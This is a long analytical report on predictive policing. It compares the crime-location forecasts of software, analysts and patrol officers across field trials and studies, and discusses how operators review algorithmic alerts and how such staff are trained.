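The cost may put off smaller forces. The intelligence department in the study had about 15 full-time staff, who also did work other than CAS. A force with one analyst can't afford a separate go-between, but several forces could share one, as they could share the statisticians. A shared go-between would know each district less well and depend more on local officers for facts about locks, arrests and car parks.

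## Who forecasts crime locations better: analysts, officers or software?

A department needs to know whether its software forecasts crime locations better than its staff do before it decides who should run the software. This is easier to test than most of the operator's work because researchers can compare forecasts with the crimes that follow.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose software marks 2 per cent of a city's area and 12 per cent of the next month's burglaries happen there. The marked places had six times as many burglaries as an equal area chosen at random would have on average. Criminologists call this ratio, 12 divided by 2, the predictive accuracy index.

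Burglaries cluster, so almost any sensible method beats random choice, and a ratio of 6 is less impressive than it sounds. It is fairer to compare the software with the cheapest method the department already has. If a map of last year's burglaries captures 11 per cent in an area of the same size, its ratio is 5.5, and the software adds little. In a city with 500 burglaries a year, the software would capture five more than the map.

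The ratio can mislead if two methods mark different amounts of land. A method that marks 0.1 per cent of the city and captures 1.5 per cent of the burglaries scores 15, although it misses nearly all of them. The ratio also rises when a district includes a lot of empty countryside, because land chosen at random then captures few burglaries. So a comparison should use the same district and the same amount of marked land for each method.

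Another measure is the share of forecasts that are followed by a crime. A patrol officer can use it to estimate how often a visit will be to the right place at the right time. This share is always low for small areas and short periods, because there are far more forecasts than crimes.

Both measures work best on forecasts that the police didn't act on, since patrols may prevent the crimes.

### The model in the Kent and Los Angeles trials

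The best-known trials comparing software with analysts took place in Kent, in south-east England, and in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, had an algorithm and a crime analyst each predict crime in twenty boxes, 150 metres square. In most districts, they picked a new set for every 12-hour shift.

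The algorithm was the earthquake model that PredPol adapted. It gives each box a constant background rate of crime, estimated from the past 365 days, and adds a boost after each crime that fades with time. For a box with one recent crime, the formula is:

rate = μ + θω e^(−ω*t*)

Here μ is the background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, ω is how fast the boost fades, and *t* is the number of days since the crime. The model adds a boost for each recent crime.

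In an invented example, box A has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year. Let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1. Immediately after a crime, the boost is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles the rate to 0.04. The rate falls to about 0.03 after a week and 0.021 after a month, almost back to the background rate. Box B has had no recent crime but has a higher background rate of 0.035. Box A therefore ranks above box B for just under three days, then falls below it again.

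The algorithm estimates which crimes set off others, because the data don't show this directly. If a second crime happens in box A a week after the first, when two-thirds of the rate comes from the background and one-third from the boost, the algorithm counts the second crime as two-thirds background and one-third aftershock. It does the same for every crime in the data, recalculates μ, θ and ω from the totals, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. In the trials it did this at 4 a.m. every day and put the twenty highest-ranked boxes on a map.

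### What the analysts had to work with

The analysts could use any information and method. The Kent analyst had to place 80 boxes a day, covering two shifts in each of two districts, Maidstone and Sevenoaks, which took three to four hours. The analyst mainly considered where prolific offenders and their associates lived and worked, and gave more weight to burglaries near those places.

In Los Angeles, three analysts each covered one police division and spent one and a half to two hours a day forecasting. They mostly used maps of the past seven days' crimes, along with some street intelligence, and placed their forecast boxes on recent clusters.

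Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy using boxes that no patrol had received. In Kent, patrols received neither set of boxes for 58 days, so the researchers could score both sets against the same crimes. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, patrols received one set each day, and the researchers scored the other. They also calculated afterwards how well a simple count of the past seven days' crimes would have performed.

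| District | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 60 of 615 crimes (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 38 of 615 (6.2%) |
| Sevenoaks | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 20 of 576 (3.5%) |
| Los Angeles Southwest | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 27 of 933 (2.9%) |

The algorithm captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as large a share of crime as the analysts did. The result is clearest in Los Angeles. The two Kent results reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction, and both would narrowly miss it with a two-sided test. But the algorithm did better in all three comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

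The last column shows that none of the analysts did significantly better than a count of last week's crimes, even though they worked for hours each day and a spreadsheet can produce the count in seconds. Depending on the district, 8 to 19 per cent of the boxes they chose were in places that had no crime during the experiment. Mohler and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to keep enough places in mind to fill twenty boxes every shift.

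### Was it the aftershocks or the longer memory?

The algorithm had a year of data, while the Los Angeles analysts concentrated on one week. The obvious comparison was therefore a map of the past year's crimes, but the trials didn't include one. Without it, we can't tell how much of the algorithm's advantage came from predicting crimes that follow soon after others nearby, and how much came from identifying places where crime is always high.

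How far back each forecast looked may have mattered more. In Southwest, 97 per cent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62 per cent were still there after 30 days. For the analyst's boxes, the figures were 27 per cent and about 3 per cent, because the analyst was following recent crimes around the division. If the longer history did matter more, a department could get part of the benefit by telling its analysts to map crimes over a longer period.

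Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on past data in which models of this kind beat maps of long-term hot spots. In the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, the PredPol model also usually beat a long-term map that started with the same year of crime data. Modeling aftershocks therefore probably does improve forecasts, though a simulation of patrols is weaker evidence than a field test.

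Other work suggests that simple maps are hard to beat. *Spatiotemporal crime prediction in Northern Ireland*, a thesis, found that hot-spot mapping was the most accurate of three techniques for every type of crime when each was used alone. Jerry Ratcliffe, who led the Philadelphia study of patrol officers, described a 2024 Swedish study at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). Adding information about places and their residents made the forecasts more accurate, but past crimes alone still did "a really good job".

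### Did the patrols reduce crime?

Mohler and colleagues also tested what happened when police followed the forecasts, over a total of 510 days across three Los Angeles divisions. Each day a random draw decided whether a division's officers received the algorithm's boxes or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers visited the boxes when they had time, for an average of about half an hour per box per day.

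On days when the algorithm chose the boxes, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol in them was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 per cent. On days when analysts chose the boxes, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The algorithm's 7.4 per cent reduction in crime is relative to no patrols in the boxes at all, though people often take it to be relative to the analysts' results. Ratcliffe said at the National Academies workshop that predictive policing should be compared with what police already do, not with an absence of policing.

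The trial also doesn't establish that the algorithm's patrols worked better than the analysts'. From the published figures, the difference between their effects is about half a crime per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7. A difference that size could easily be due to chance, even though only one of the two effects was statistically significant on its own.

Because the days were assigned at random, their crime counts can be compared directly. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's boxes and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. These counts don't show a difference between the two methods, though they are too small to rule out one of a few per cent.

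Patrol time was also not assigned at random. Officers have more time to patrol the boxes when fewer people call the police, so a quiet day could have long patrols and little crime even if the patrols prevented nothing.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In Philadelphia, property crime was 31 per cent lower where a marked car patrolled the forecast squares, but Ratcliffe told the workshop that this amounted to three crimes over three months in three squares. R Street Institute describes a randomised evaluation of a model that the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built itself. The evaluation found no meaningful drop in property crime. Neither experiment compared software with an analyst, and patrols can achieve little even when the forecast is accurate.

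### What the trials leave out

Each accuracy test had only one analyst, and two people can't represent the whole profession. A better or worse analyst in Maidstone might have changed the result there. The two analysts used very different methods and both lost, which eases this concern somewhat.

The paper also discloses that Mohler and a co-author founded PredPol, and that three others sat on its board of advisers. The other two authors worked for the police forces that took part. The random draw and the head-to-head scoring protect against some kinds of bias, but a repeat of the trial by an independent team would be more convincing.

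The analysts' task was also narrow. Picking twenty boxes per shift suits a program that can score thousands of them, but analysts normally do other work too. The Kent analyst knew a great deal about prolific offenders, which might help a detective decide whom to visit. In the trial, this knowledge counted only if a crime happened in a box the analyst had picked.

The trials didn't test who explains a forecast better, because nobody had to explain one. They also can't show whether an analyst would have caught the software's mistakes, because crime reports went into the algorithm automatically and no one could reject a box.

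### Officers' hot spots in Northern Ireland

Patrol officers' forecasts look much worse than analysts' at first. In *Place-based Statistical Versus Clinical Predictions of Crime Hot Spots and Harm Locations*, Macbeth and Ariel (2019) compared areas that officers had drawn on a map with streets where records showed a lot of crime. They concluded that officers had nearly always misplaced the areas and that preventive patrols should follow statistics. They thought professional judgement was better suited to deciding what to do at a hot spot.

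*Evidence-Based vs. Experience-Based Targeting of Crime and Harm Hotspots in Northern Ireland* (Macbeth, 2015) describes the data, which come from the north-west of Northern Ireland. In 2014 officers there drew 79 areas for extra patrols, which the police called "Waymarkers". Macbeth divided the region into 19,217 street segments, mostly stretches between two junctions. She classed 263 as hot because they had far more crime and antisocial behaviour than the average affected segment.

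The Waymarkers included 4,070 segments, of which 97.6 per cent weren't hot. They also missed 164 of the 263 hot segments. The hot segments accounted for 39 per cent of incidents, while the Waymarkers, with about fifteen times as many segments, accounted for only 31 per cent. The officers' maps were clearly too broad to show where a patrol car should stop.

But the 97.6 per cent figure makes the officers look worse than they were. Only 263 segments were hot, so even if an officer with perfect knowledge had drawn areas of the same total size, 93.5 per cent of the segments in them would still have been cold. One Waymarker covered most of the town of Strabane, and an area that large will always include many quiet streets.

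The officers also did better than chance. About 2.4 per cent of the segments inside the Waymarkers were hot, compared with 1.1 per cent of those outside. Macbeth reports an odds ratio of 2.3, which means that the odds of a segment being hot were more than twice as high inside the Waymarkers as outside. Macbeth misreads the ratio as meaning that officers picked the wrong streets more than twice as often as the right ones.

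The purposes differed too. Officers usually drew a Waymarker for about four weeks, while Macbeth measured hot segments over a year. The officers' maps also weren't purely forecasts of crime. Officers drew 35 of the 79 areas for general concerns, which included road accidents and the security situation as well as crime. Police also avoided some places because of the terrorist threat, and were under pressure to divide patrols equally between Nationalist and Unionist communities.

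Most importantly, the comparison favoured the statistical method, because Macbeth used the crimes of 2014 to identify the hot segments of 2014, whereas officers drew their areas during the year, before they could know where the rest of its crimes would happen. She acknowledges that her comparison was descriptive and didn't test which method predicted more future crime. A fairer test would have used the hot segments of 2013.

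Those segments would probably have done well for crime as a whole. The correlation between a segment's incidents in 2013 and in 2014 was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For burglary it was about zero, partly because Macbeth included only segments with at least one burglary in three years. A segment with exactly one burglary had none in the other two years, which pushes the correlation down. Even so, last year's map is easier to beat for software that forecasts burglary in a quiet rural region than it would be for software that forecasts all crime.

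### Asking officers in Cambridgeshire to name the worst streets

*Evidence vs. Professional Judgment in Ranking “Power Few” Crime Targets* (2019) reports a more direct test. A senior officer in Cambridgeshire, in eastern England, visited shift briefings and asked officers to write down the ten streets in their area with the most crime. They couldn't confer or look anything up. He then compared their lists with three years of recorded crime.

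On average, police officers named 2.3 of the ten streets correctly, and nobody named more than six. Officers in cities did better than those who covered market towns and villages. Experience made no visible difference, whether measured by total years of service or time in that area. Confidence didn't predict accuracy either.

This is a serious problem for a department that relies on its longest-serving officers to predict where crime will happen. One explanation in the study is that intuition improves only with regular patterns and quick feedback, and patrol work offers little of either. No officer attends most of the crimes in an area, and officers who prevent a burglary get no sign that they did.

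The test was strict, however. Officers often named Crabtree, a group of residential cul-de-sacs in Peterborough. It had 186 recorded crimes in three years and ranked 44th, so it was a reasonable place to worry about, but naming it scored the same as naming a street with no crime. The test also measured officers' memory of past totals rather than their ability to predict next week's crime. They weren't allowed to consult a crime map, which an operator would have on screen. The result shows that experience can't replace the map, but the test didn't measure whether experience adds anything to it.

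### Plainfield and the problem of rare crimes

Some field checks of commercial software have found very low accuracy. The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought forecasts from Geolitica, formerly PredPol, but rarely used them. This made the city a good place to test the forecasts, because patrols had little chance to prevent the predicted crimes. For *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup's reporters compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with the city's crime reports. They counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the predicted box during the predicted shift.

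For robbery and serious assault, 0.6 per cent of the forecasts were correct, and for burglary 0.1 per cent. The software correctly forecast 34 of the 336 crimes of the types it covered, or about 10 per cent. The reporters had enlarged the boxes to 600 feet across to allow for imprecise addresses, which made a forecast more likely to count as correct.

The percentages are low partly because Geolitica made about 80 forecasts a day in a city with roughly one relevant crime a day. If each crime had matched one forecast, even perfect software would have been correct only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The rate was similarly low in the Los Angeles trial that favoured the algorithm, where it captured about one crime for every hundred boxes in Southwest.

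The Markup judged the software slightly better than random choice, but didn't calculate how well random boxes, last year's map or a local analyst would have done, so its check doesn't show whether the forecasts were worse than those alternatives. It does show that an officer who visited 1,000 of the burglary boxes would have found about one where a burglary happened during that shift of more than 11 hours.

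Individual successes can make the software look more accurate than it is. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes a Plainfield sergeant who praised the software on Geolitica's website because a robbery had taken place ten feet from a forecast location. With 80 forecasts a day, a few such hits are bound to happen, and people remember them. A police captain later said he didn't know of the incident and that the department had rarely, if ever, used the software.

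According to the same article, the police chief of Elgin, a suburb of Chicago, wrote in 2019 that officers questioned the forecasts and believed they could make similar ones from their own knowledge of crime trends. The Cambridgeshire results give reason to doubt that belief until someone tests it. But when Elgin raised its concerns, the company warned that the software might not work particularly well where there was little crime.

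### Analysts and software together

None of these trials tested the arrangement most departments use, in which software proposes places and a person accepts or changes them. In Kent and Los Angeles, the analysts and the algorithm chose boxes separately. Only 9 to 14 per cent of their boxes coincided, so the analysts mostly chose places the algorithm had not. Some of those places did have crimes, and a combined list might have beaten either list alone, or it might have done worse if the analysts had replaced good boxes with bad ones.

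Some indirect evidence supports combining methods. Macbeth and Ariel mention a 2015 study by Gorr and Lee in which a density map performed better when some non-statistical rules were added. They suspect the improvement may reflect a weakness of density maps, or the study's focus on temporary hot spots. Fixed rules also differ from an analyst's judgement about a particular week.

Experiments on court decisions are less encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes one in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted defendants' behavior more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. This may not hold for crime analysts, who may know more about their districts than the participants knew about the defendants.

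A department could test this at little cost. Each day the software would pick twenty boxes, and the analyst could replace up to five of them and write down why. For several months, the department would withhold both lists from patrols, along with a third list of the twenty boxes with the most crime over the past year. It could then count how many crimes occurred in each list's boxes. It would also learn whether the analyst's replacements had more crime than the boxes they replaced, and which of the analyst's reasons were worth acting on.

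## Can operators tell when the software is wrong?

The analysts in Kent and Los Angeles had to pick places from a blank map. Judging an alert may be easier than that, because one fact, such as an arrest, can be enough to reject the alert. But judging one may be harder, because the operator has already seen the software's answer.

The best sign of a good operator is that burglaries follow the alerts they accept more often than the alerts they reject, since a single week with few burglaries proves little.

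### Why operators accept doubtful alerts

Some of the departments in *Criminal Futures* reported accepting about 50 per cent of their alerts, and others up to 80 per cent. Senior officers told operators that they could trust their own judgement and needn't worry about the consequences of a wrong decision, but many operators still weren't sure they dared to reject an alert. Several hinted that it was safer to accept a doubtful one than to justify a rejection after a burglary had happened. Official guidance added to the pressure by telling operators to reject an alert only if they knew something that clearly contradicted it.

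This caution makes sense for the operator, if not for the department. If an operator rejects an alert and a burglary follows, there is a victim and a record of the rejection. If the operator accepts an alert and no burglary follows, the patrols may have scared the burglar away, so nobody can show that the alert was bad, even if it wasted a week of police time.

Automation bias, which researchers have documented in aviation and health care, could produce the same high acceptance rate. An operator with automation bias believes the alert, whereas one who fears blame may think it worthless and send it out anyway. Reassurance from a manager might help the operator who fears blame, but it won't help one who believes the alert.

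### Rejecting an alert on a gut feeling

Operators who did reject alerts often struggled to say why. Egbert and Leese had expected them to give formal reasons, such as an anti-trigger missing from the data, but many cited gut feelings. One said that an operator sometimes had to overrule the machine on a gut feeling alone, and that it was usually "not that far off".

He may be right. Someone who has read thousands of burglary reports might recognise an odd one before they can say why it's odd. But he had no count of his successes, and the Cambridgeshire officers' confidence didn't predict how well they knew their worst streets.

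Another operator said "gut feeling" was a bit of an exaggeration and that he meant experience. He described a wealthy neighbourhood of old houses that has no burglaries all summer and then two or three in a row. He would expect more within two to five days, whether or not the software classed the burglaries as near repeats.

This is really a rule, and a department could test it by searching its records for similar neighbourhoods where two burglaries followed a quiet summer, then counting how often another occurred within five days. If that happened often, the developers could add the rule to the software. The operator also seems to have relied on much the same pattern as PRECOBS, with a different threshold.

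Some departments expected operators to give reasons for rejecting an alert. Egbert and Leese point out that this puts a person with a hunch at a disadvantage against a calculation, even if the hunch is more accurate. The requirement probably discourages some good rejections. A department could avoid this by accepting "hunch" as a reason, as long as the operator records it, and after a year it would know whether the hunches were accurate.

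### What a second person and a checklist demand

Two safeguards in the study, the written checklist and the "four-eyes" rule, were meant to help operators challenge the software. Under the four-eyes rule, the operator first explains their reasons to a colleague. In another department, a team discussed the PRECOBS alerts every morning.

A colleague makes the operator put a reason into words and shares the blame if the decision turns out badly. How many errors this catches depends on whether the colleague thinks independently. Suppose each alone would spot 60 per cent of the bad alerts. If they judge separately and their misses are unrelated, together they will spot 84 per cent. If the colleague just agrees with the operator, the figure stays at 60 per cent. The colleague should therefore read the burglary report before hearing the operator's opinion, which the four-eyes rule as described didn't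 require.

The checklist requires operators to do research rather than persuade. An operator who fills it in from the PRECOBS screen, without reading the officer's description or phoning a detective, has checked very little.

A checklist also doesn't specify how much each answer should count. One of its questions is whether anyone saw the offender, but operators disagreed about whether a sighting was enough to reject an alert. To settle this, the department would need figures on how often burglars return after someone has seen them.

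Both safeguards make it easier to disagree with the software, but Egbert and Leese didn't test whether the safeguards make operators more accurate.

### What an acceptance rate can't show

Suppose the software issues 100 alerts and burglaries follow 20 of them. Two operators each review all 100 and reject 50. One rejects alerts at random, while the other is skilled at spotting the bad ones. For now, assume patrols have no effect on burglaries.

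| | Random operator | Skilled operator |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Burglaries after the 50 accepted alerts | 10 (20%) | 16 (32%) |
| Burglaries after the 50 rejected alerts | 10 (20%) | 4 (8%) |

The acceptance rates are identical, but the skilled operator has raised the share of correct alerts from 20 to 32 per cent. Patrols visit the same number of areas and are in the right place six more times.

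The department can't recognise this skill from the accepted alerts alone. Burglaries follow 32 per cent of the alerts the skilled operator accepts, but an operator who rejected alerts at random could match that figure with better software, if burglaries followed 32 per cent of all its alerts. Burglaries would then also follow 32 per cent of the alerts the random operator rejected, compared with 8 per cent for the skilled operator. So the department has to keep its rejected alerts and count the burglaries that follow them.

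Patrols complicate the comparison because they go only to the accepted alerts. If they prevent half of the burglaries there, the random operator will have 5 burglaries after accepted alerts and 10 after rejected ones, and will seem to reject the wrong alerts. The skilled operator will have 8 and 4, and will seem less skilled than they are.

To get around this, the department could withhold extra patrols from a random half of the accepted alerts. For the skilled operator, about 8 burglaries would follow the 25 accepted alerts that got no extra patrols, compared with 4 after the 50 rejected ones. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time. Smaller differences in skill would take more alerts to detect.

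Acceptance rates also depend on the software's settings. Some senior analysts tightened the criteria when there were too many alerts, and one also relaxed them again when little was happening.

Suppose an analyst accepts 50 of 100 alerts, then tightens the criteria for alerts, which removes 30 that the analyst would have rejected. The acceptance rate rises to 50 out of 70, or 71 per cent, although patrols get the same alerts as before. Some of the difference between the German and Swiss departments could have come from such settings.

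Changing the criteria in effect rejects many alerts at once, but it leaves none to follow up because the software never issues them. A department could solve this by running the old settings in the background and saving the alerts they produce. It should also record when an operator rejects an alert only because no car is free, since that doesn't mean the operator thought the software was wrong.

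### Silent alerts in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe

No police force or evaluator seems to have published a follow-up of rejected alerts, though the evaluation of PRECOBS in Baden-Württemberg came close. Gerstner describes an experiment in the winter of 2017–18 in which operators in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe reviewed alerts as usual. They entered the number of each accepted alert into a web application, which randomly assigned the alert to be sent to patrols or withheld. Of 171 accepted alerts, 95 were sent and 76 were withheld.

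Gerstner defends the ethics of withholding police warnings by arguing that nobody had proved that the alerts prevented burglaries, and that the officers they tied up might have been more useful elsewhere. Operators could also send officers to an area regardless of the draw if they saw an unusual local problem, and did so five times.

The experiment left out the alerts that operators had rejected, so it can't show whether they rejected the right ones. But it does provide evidence about another part of their judgement. PRECOBS issues automatic alerts only for burglaries inside areas where near repeats have been common. If a burglary happens just outside such an area, the operator can decide to issue an alert anyway. This allows the operator to correct the software when it misses something, which nobody can do by rejecting alerts. Operators used this power a lot: 119 of the 171 alerts were their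 own and only 40 were automatic. (The other 12 were a third type, called "free" alerts.)

Gerstner counted whether at least one more burglary happened within 500 metres and seven days:

| | Automatic alerts | Operators' own alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kept silent | 6 of 18 (33%) | 9 of 56 (16%) |
| Sent to patrols | 4 of 22 (18%) | 17 of 63 (27%) |

Automatic alerts were correct about twice as often as the operators' own among the silent alerts, but the operators' alerts seem more accurate among those that went to patrols. A department that looked only at the alerts it had acted on, as most departments do, would have concluded that operators forecast better than the software.

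The silent alerts are the better test of accuracy because patrols had less chance to affect the result. But the numbers are so small that chance could easily explain the differences. The operators also had a harder task, because their alerts covered places where the developers had previously found fewer near repeats. Gerstner nevertheless questions whether so many operator alerts were worthwhile. He suggests that an alert's success may depend mainly on where the burglary happened and less on how the burglar behaved. If so, operators who study the method of entry may be focusing on the less useful clue.

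Police spent more time near the burglary even when the alert was silent, because they respond to burglaries anyway. GPS data from police vehicles showed that this time rose by an average of 70 per cent for silent alerts and 147 per cent for alerts sent to patrols, compared with the two weeks before. In Karlsruhe the increases were 24 and 31 per cent, so sending an alert there made little difference to where officers went.

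The simple comparison showed no clear effect of sending alerts. After adjusting for factors such as the distance to the nearest main road, Gerstner estimated that each alert sent to patrols prevented about 0.3 burglaries. An effect that large would make many good alerts look like false alarms.

### Do officers trust only the software that agrees with them?

*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes appropriate reliance on AI in police work as avoiding both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance of its recommendations. Automation bias is a form of complacency. The opposite problem is trusting software only when it confirms what the operator already thinks, which makes the software nearly useless as a source of new information.

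Two of the same researchers had earlier tested which problem is more common among police officers. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) recruited 124 Dutch officers for an online experiment. Each officer read up to three scenarios, in which offenders were fleeing a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. The officer had to choose one of two places to go to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

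The researchers had interviewed police beforehand to find out which place most officers would choose. In the robbery, for instance, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended either this place or the other one, at random, and gave a reason for its advice in about half of the cases. Altogether the officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7:

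| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Advice conflicted with police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice agreed with police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted the AI's advice about 0.4 points more on average when it agreed with police judgement. Giving a reason for the advice had no statistically significant effect. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias and don't follow AI blindly.

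The scores don't support the paper's stronger claim that officers trust only advice that confirms what they thought, because even conflicting advice without a reason scored above the midpoint of 4. The effect on behaviour may also be small. Each extra point of trust went with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the advice, so a gap of 0.4 points would correspond to only about 10 per cent higher odds.

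More importantly, neither place was the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether officers were right to reject the advice.

Trusting advice more when it matches one's own judgement can also be reasonable. Suppose an officer and the software each choose correctly between two places 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 84 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the software is right only half the time, so the officer should trust it less.

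Overriding the software becomes a mistake if the software is clearly better than the officer. If the officer is right 60 per cent of the time and the software 80 per cent, the software is right in 73 per cent of their disagreements, and the officer should usually defer to it. But officers can't know whether the software is better unless somebody has measured both success rates.

The software's mistakes are often related to officers' own, because it learns from reports that officers wrote. If officers have recorded too much crime in one neighbourhood, both they and the software may expect more crime there. Their agreement is then much less reassuring than it seems. Selten and colleagues warn that officers won't correct software errors that match their own biases.

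### Retired officers and lay users

The tasks in a later experiment did have right answers. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 retired Dutch police officers with 180 people who had no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes written to resemble a police officer's diary and chose a hotspot to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, a text explanation, a graphic, or both.

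The retired officers chose correctly in about four rounds out of eight and the lay users in about three. No form of explanation helped either group rely on the assistant more appropriately.

The researchers had decided in advance which hotspots were correct. The assistant was right in four rounds and the notes in five. So the retired officers did no better than someone who accepted every recommendation, and slightly worse than someone who always followed the notes. A participant who followed the notes only when the notes described long experience in the area, and otherwise followed the assistant, would have been right in six rounds. But participants didn't learn their scores until the end, so they could not discover this.

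The design may also have made it hard for explanations to help. The assistant supposedly had good data about the location in four rounds and poor data in the other four, and it was right in two rounds of each kind. Even someone who understood exactly how good the data were couldn't have used this to spot the errors.

Real explanations can be more useful than the one in the Dutch robbery scenario, which was only that robbers often flee by motorway. Officers already knew that and couldn't check it against the case. If a forecast depends mostly on one recent burglary, and the operator knows that the reported burglar was collecting his own television, an explanation that names the burglary will expose the error.

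Retired officers who saw both a text and a graphic explanation rated their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others, but their decisions were no better. This is weak evidence, because the study divided 12 officers among four groups, but it is a reason not to judge an explanation by how much operators like it.

The comments suggest that the two groups made different mistakes. Half of the retired officers said they followed their own reasoning first and looked at the assistant's recommendation afterwards. Twelve of the lay users said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went along with the assistant because checking whether it was right was too much trouble. This is a concern for departments that want to hire lay operators and rely on explanations to guide them.

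The experiment is weak evidence about whether real experience helps, because the retired officers had to rely on invented notes instead of their own knowledge of a district. It is even weaker evidence about statistical training, because Mehrotra and colleagues didn't test statisticians. Among the lay users, neither education nor self-rated knowledge of AI had a detectable effect on how appropriately they relied on the assistant, but someone can know about AI without knowing how to measure a forecast's errors.

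### British officers who ignored the forecasts

Operators can override a forecast, and so can patrol officers, by not going where it sends them. For *The ‘uberization of policing’* (2020), Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 people in four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including officers, analysts and software developers.

A chief inspector helping to develop an app hoped it would direct officers to hotspots the way Uber directs drivers to passengers. He expected some resistance, and wanted to award officers points for visiting a hotspot and completing a task there. The force would publish the scores.

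Some officers said they would switch such software off and decide for themselves where to patrol. Others said they would leave it on but rarely follow it. These were mostly statements of intent, and Sandhu and Fussey didn't measure how often officers ignored forecasts.

Awarding officers points for following the forecasts would make overrides worse. An officer would lose a point for skipping a hotspot because the suspect is already in custody, and gain one for driving there for no reason. The scores would also make the forecasts look more popular than they are. A button for reporting why a forecast seems wrong would give the department better information.

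A common complaint was that the software predicted the obvious. A detective inspector who had tried a program for domestic violence said that it picked out the people and places she already expected. This complaint is about usefulness, and the forecasts may still have been accurate. Hindsight may also be partly responsible, because a forecast can seem obvious once somebody has read it. The Cambridgeshire officers, who could name few of their ten worst streets, might still have found a list of them obvious. Officers could test themselves by writing down their own forecast before opening the software's.

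Officers also worried about bias. One pointed out that police disproportionately stop and search young black men, and another that "hotspots get hotter" when officers go to them. They understood the feedback problem well, but understanding it is a reason to distrust the whole system and doesn't reveal which of today's forecasts is wrong. Several wanted to deal with biased forecasts by giving officers more discretion. But officers' own decisions biased the stop-and-search records, so more discretion could bring back the same bias without the software.

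## How departments recruit and train operators, and what the law requires

Most departments that bought PRECOBS chose existing staff to check its alerts and sent them on a two-day course run by IfmPt, the program's maker, according to Egbert and Leese. Depending on its size, a department usually had three to six people who could do the job. Some departments also recruited analysts straight from university, as part of a wider effort to make crime analysis more professional. One expectation was that operators would have had good evaluations throughout their careers. Some Canadian services, by contrast, had moved officers who were in trouble into the analyst's office.

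Two days is probably enough to learn software that takes a few clicks to run, but not to learn how burglars work or how patrol officers fill in reports. Most of these operators presumably knew those things already, but a department that sent a newly hired clerk on the same course would have to teach the clerk both itself.

Egbert and Leese's description of the job gives some idea of what the rest includes. An operator has to understand the analysis that the software has automated, how the software uses crime data, and the weaknesses of those data. This combines domain knowledge and data literacy. It doesn't include testing whether the forecasts are any good.

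A vendor's course is unlikely to teach operators how to check whether a map of last year's burglaries would work just as well as the software, because the vendor has little reason to do so. IfmPt deserves some credit for warning customers that the program and a human may classify the same burglary differently, and for designing the coloured fields to help operators notice when this happens.

The size of the pool also affects how much operators learn on the job. Suppose a department gets 120 alerts a year and one in five is bad. In a pool of three, each operator reviews 40 alerts and sees about eight bad ones. In a pool of six, each reviews 20 and sees about four, which is very little practice. But a larger pool makes it easier to cover holidays and illness, which matters because an alert that lasts five to seven days can't wait until someone is back from leave. A department with six operators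 could get both benefits by having two of them review each alert separately, which would double each operator's practice.

### What the 2026 professional standards ask for

The newest professional standards for this kind of work are the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts' *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), published in May. The association asks for:

- a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject, or an equivalent mix of education and experience
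- at least 40 hours of basic training
- at least 16 hours of further training a year, which can include documented self-study.

The standards are voluntary, and the association only "strongly encouraged" agencies to follow them. They are meant for intelligence analysts, who study criminal groups and threats as well as crime patterns. Some of these analysts work for armies or companies. Someone who only checks burglary alerts needs less than the standards call for in some areas and more in others.

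The association lists twelve attributes agencies should look for when hiring analysts. Subject expertise comes first on the list, which also includes the use of analytical methods and "computer, technical, and digital literacy". An analyst is supposed to have all of these, so the association doesn't choose between the police insider and the statistician. But it doesn't explicitly ask for statistical expertise, and it suggests degrees that emphasise research, writing and critical thinking, so a history graduate might well qualify.

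The basic course doesn't fill this gap. The association recommends 25 topics for the 40 hours, or about an hour and a half each on average. One is crime-pattern analysis and another is data analytics and visualisation. Others, such as cyber intelligence and the marking of confidential documents, have little to do with burglary alerts. Instructors need experience in law enforcement analysis, skill in teaching adults and a certificate in analysis, but the association doesn't ask them to know statistics.

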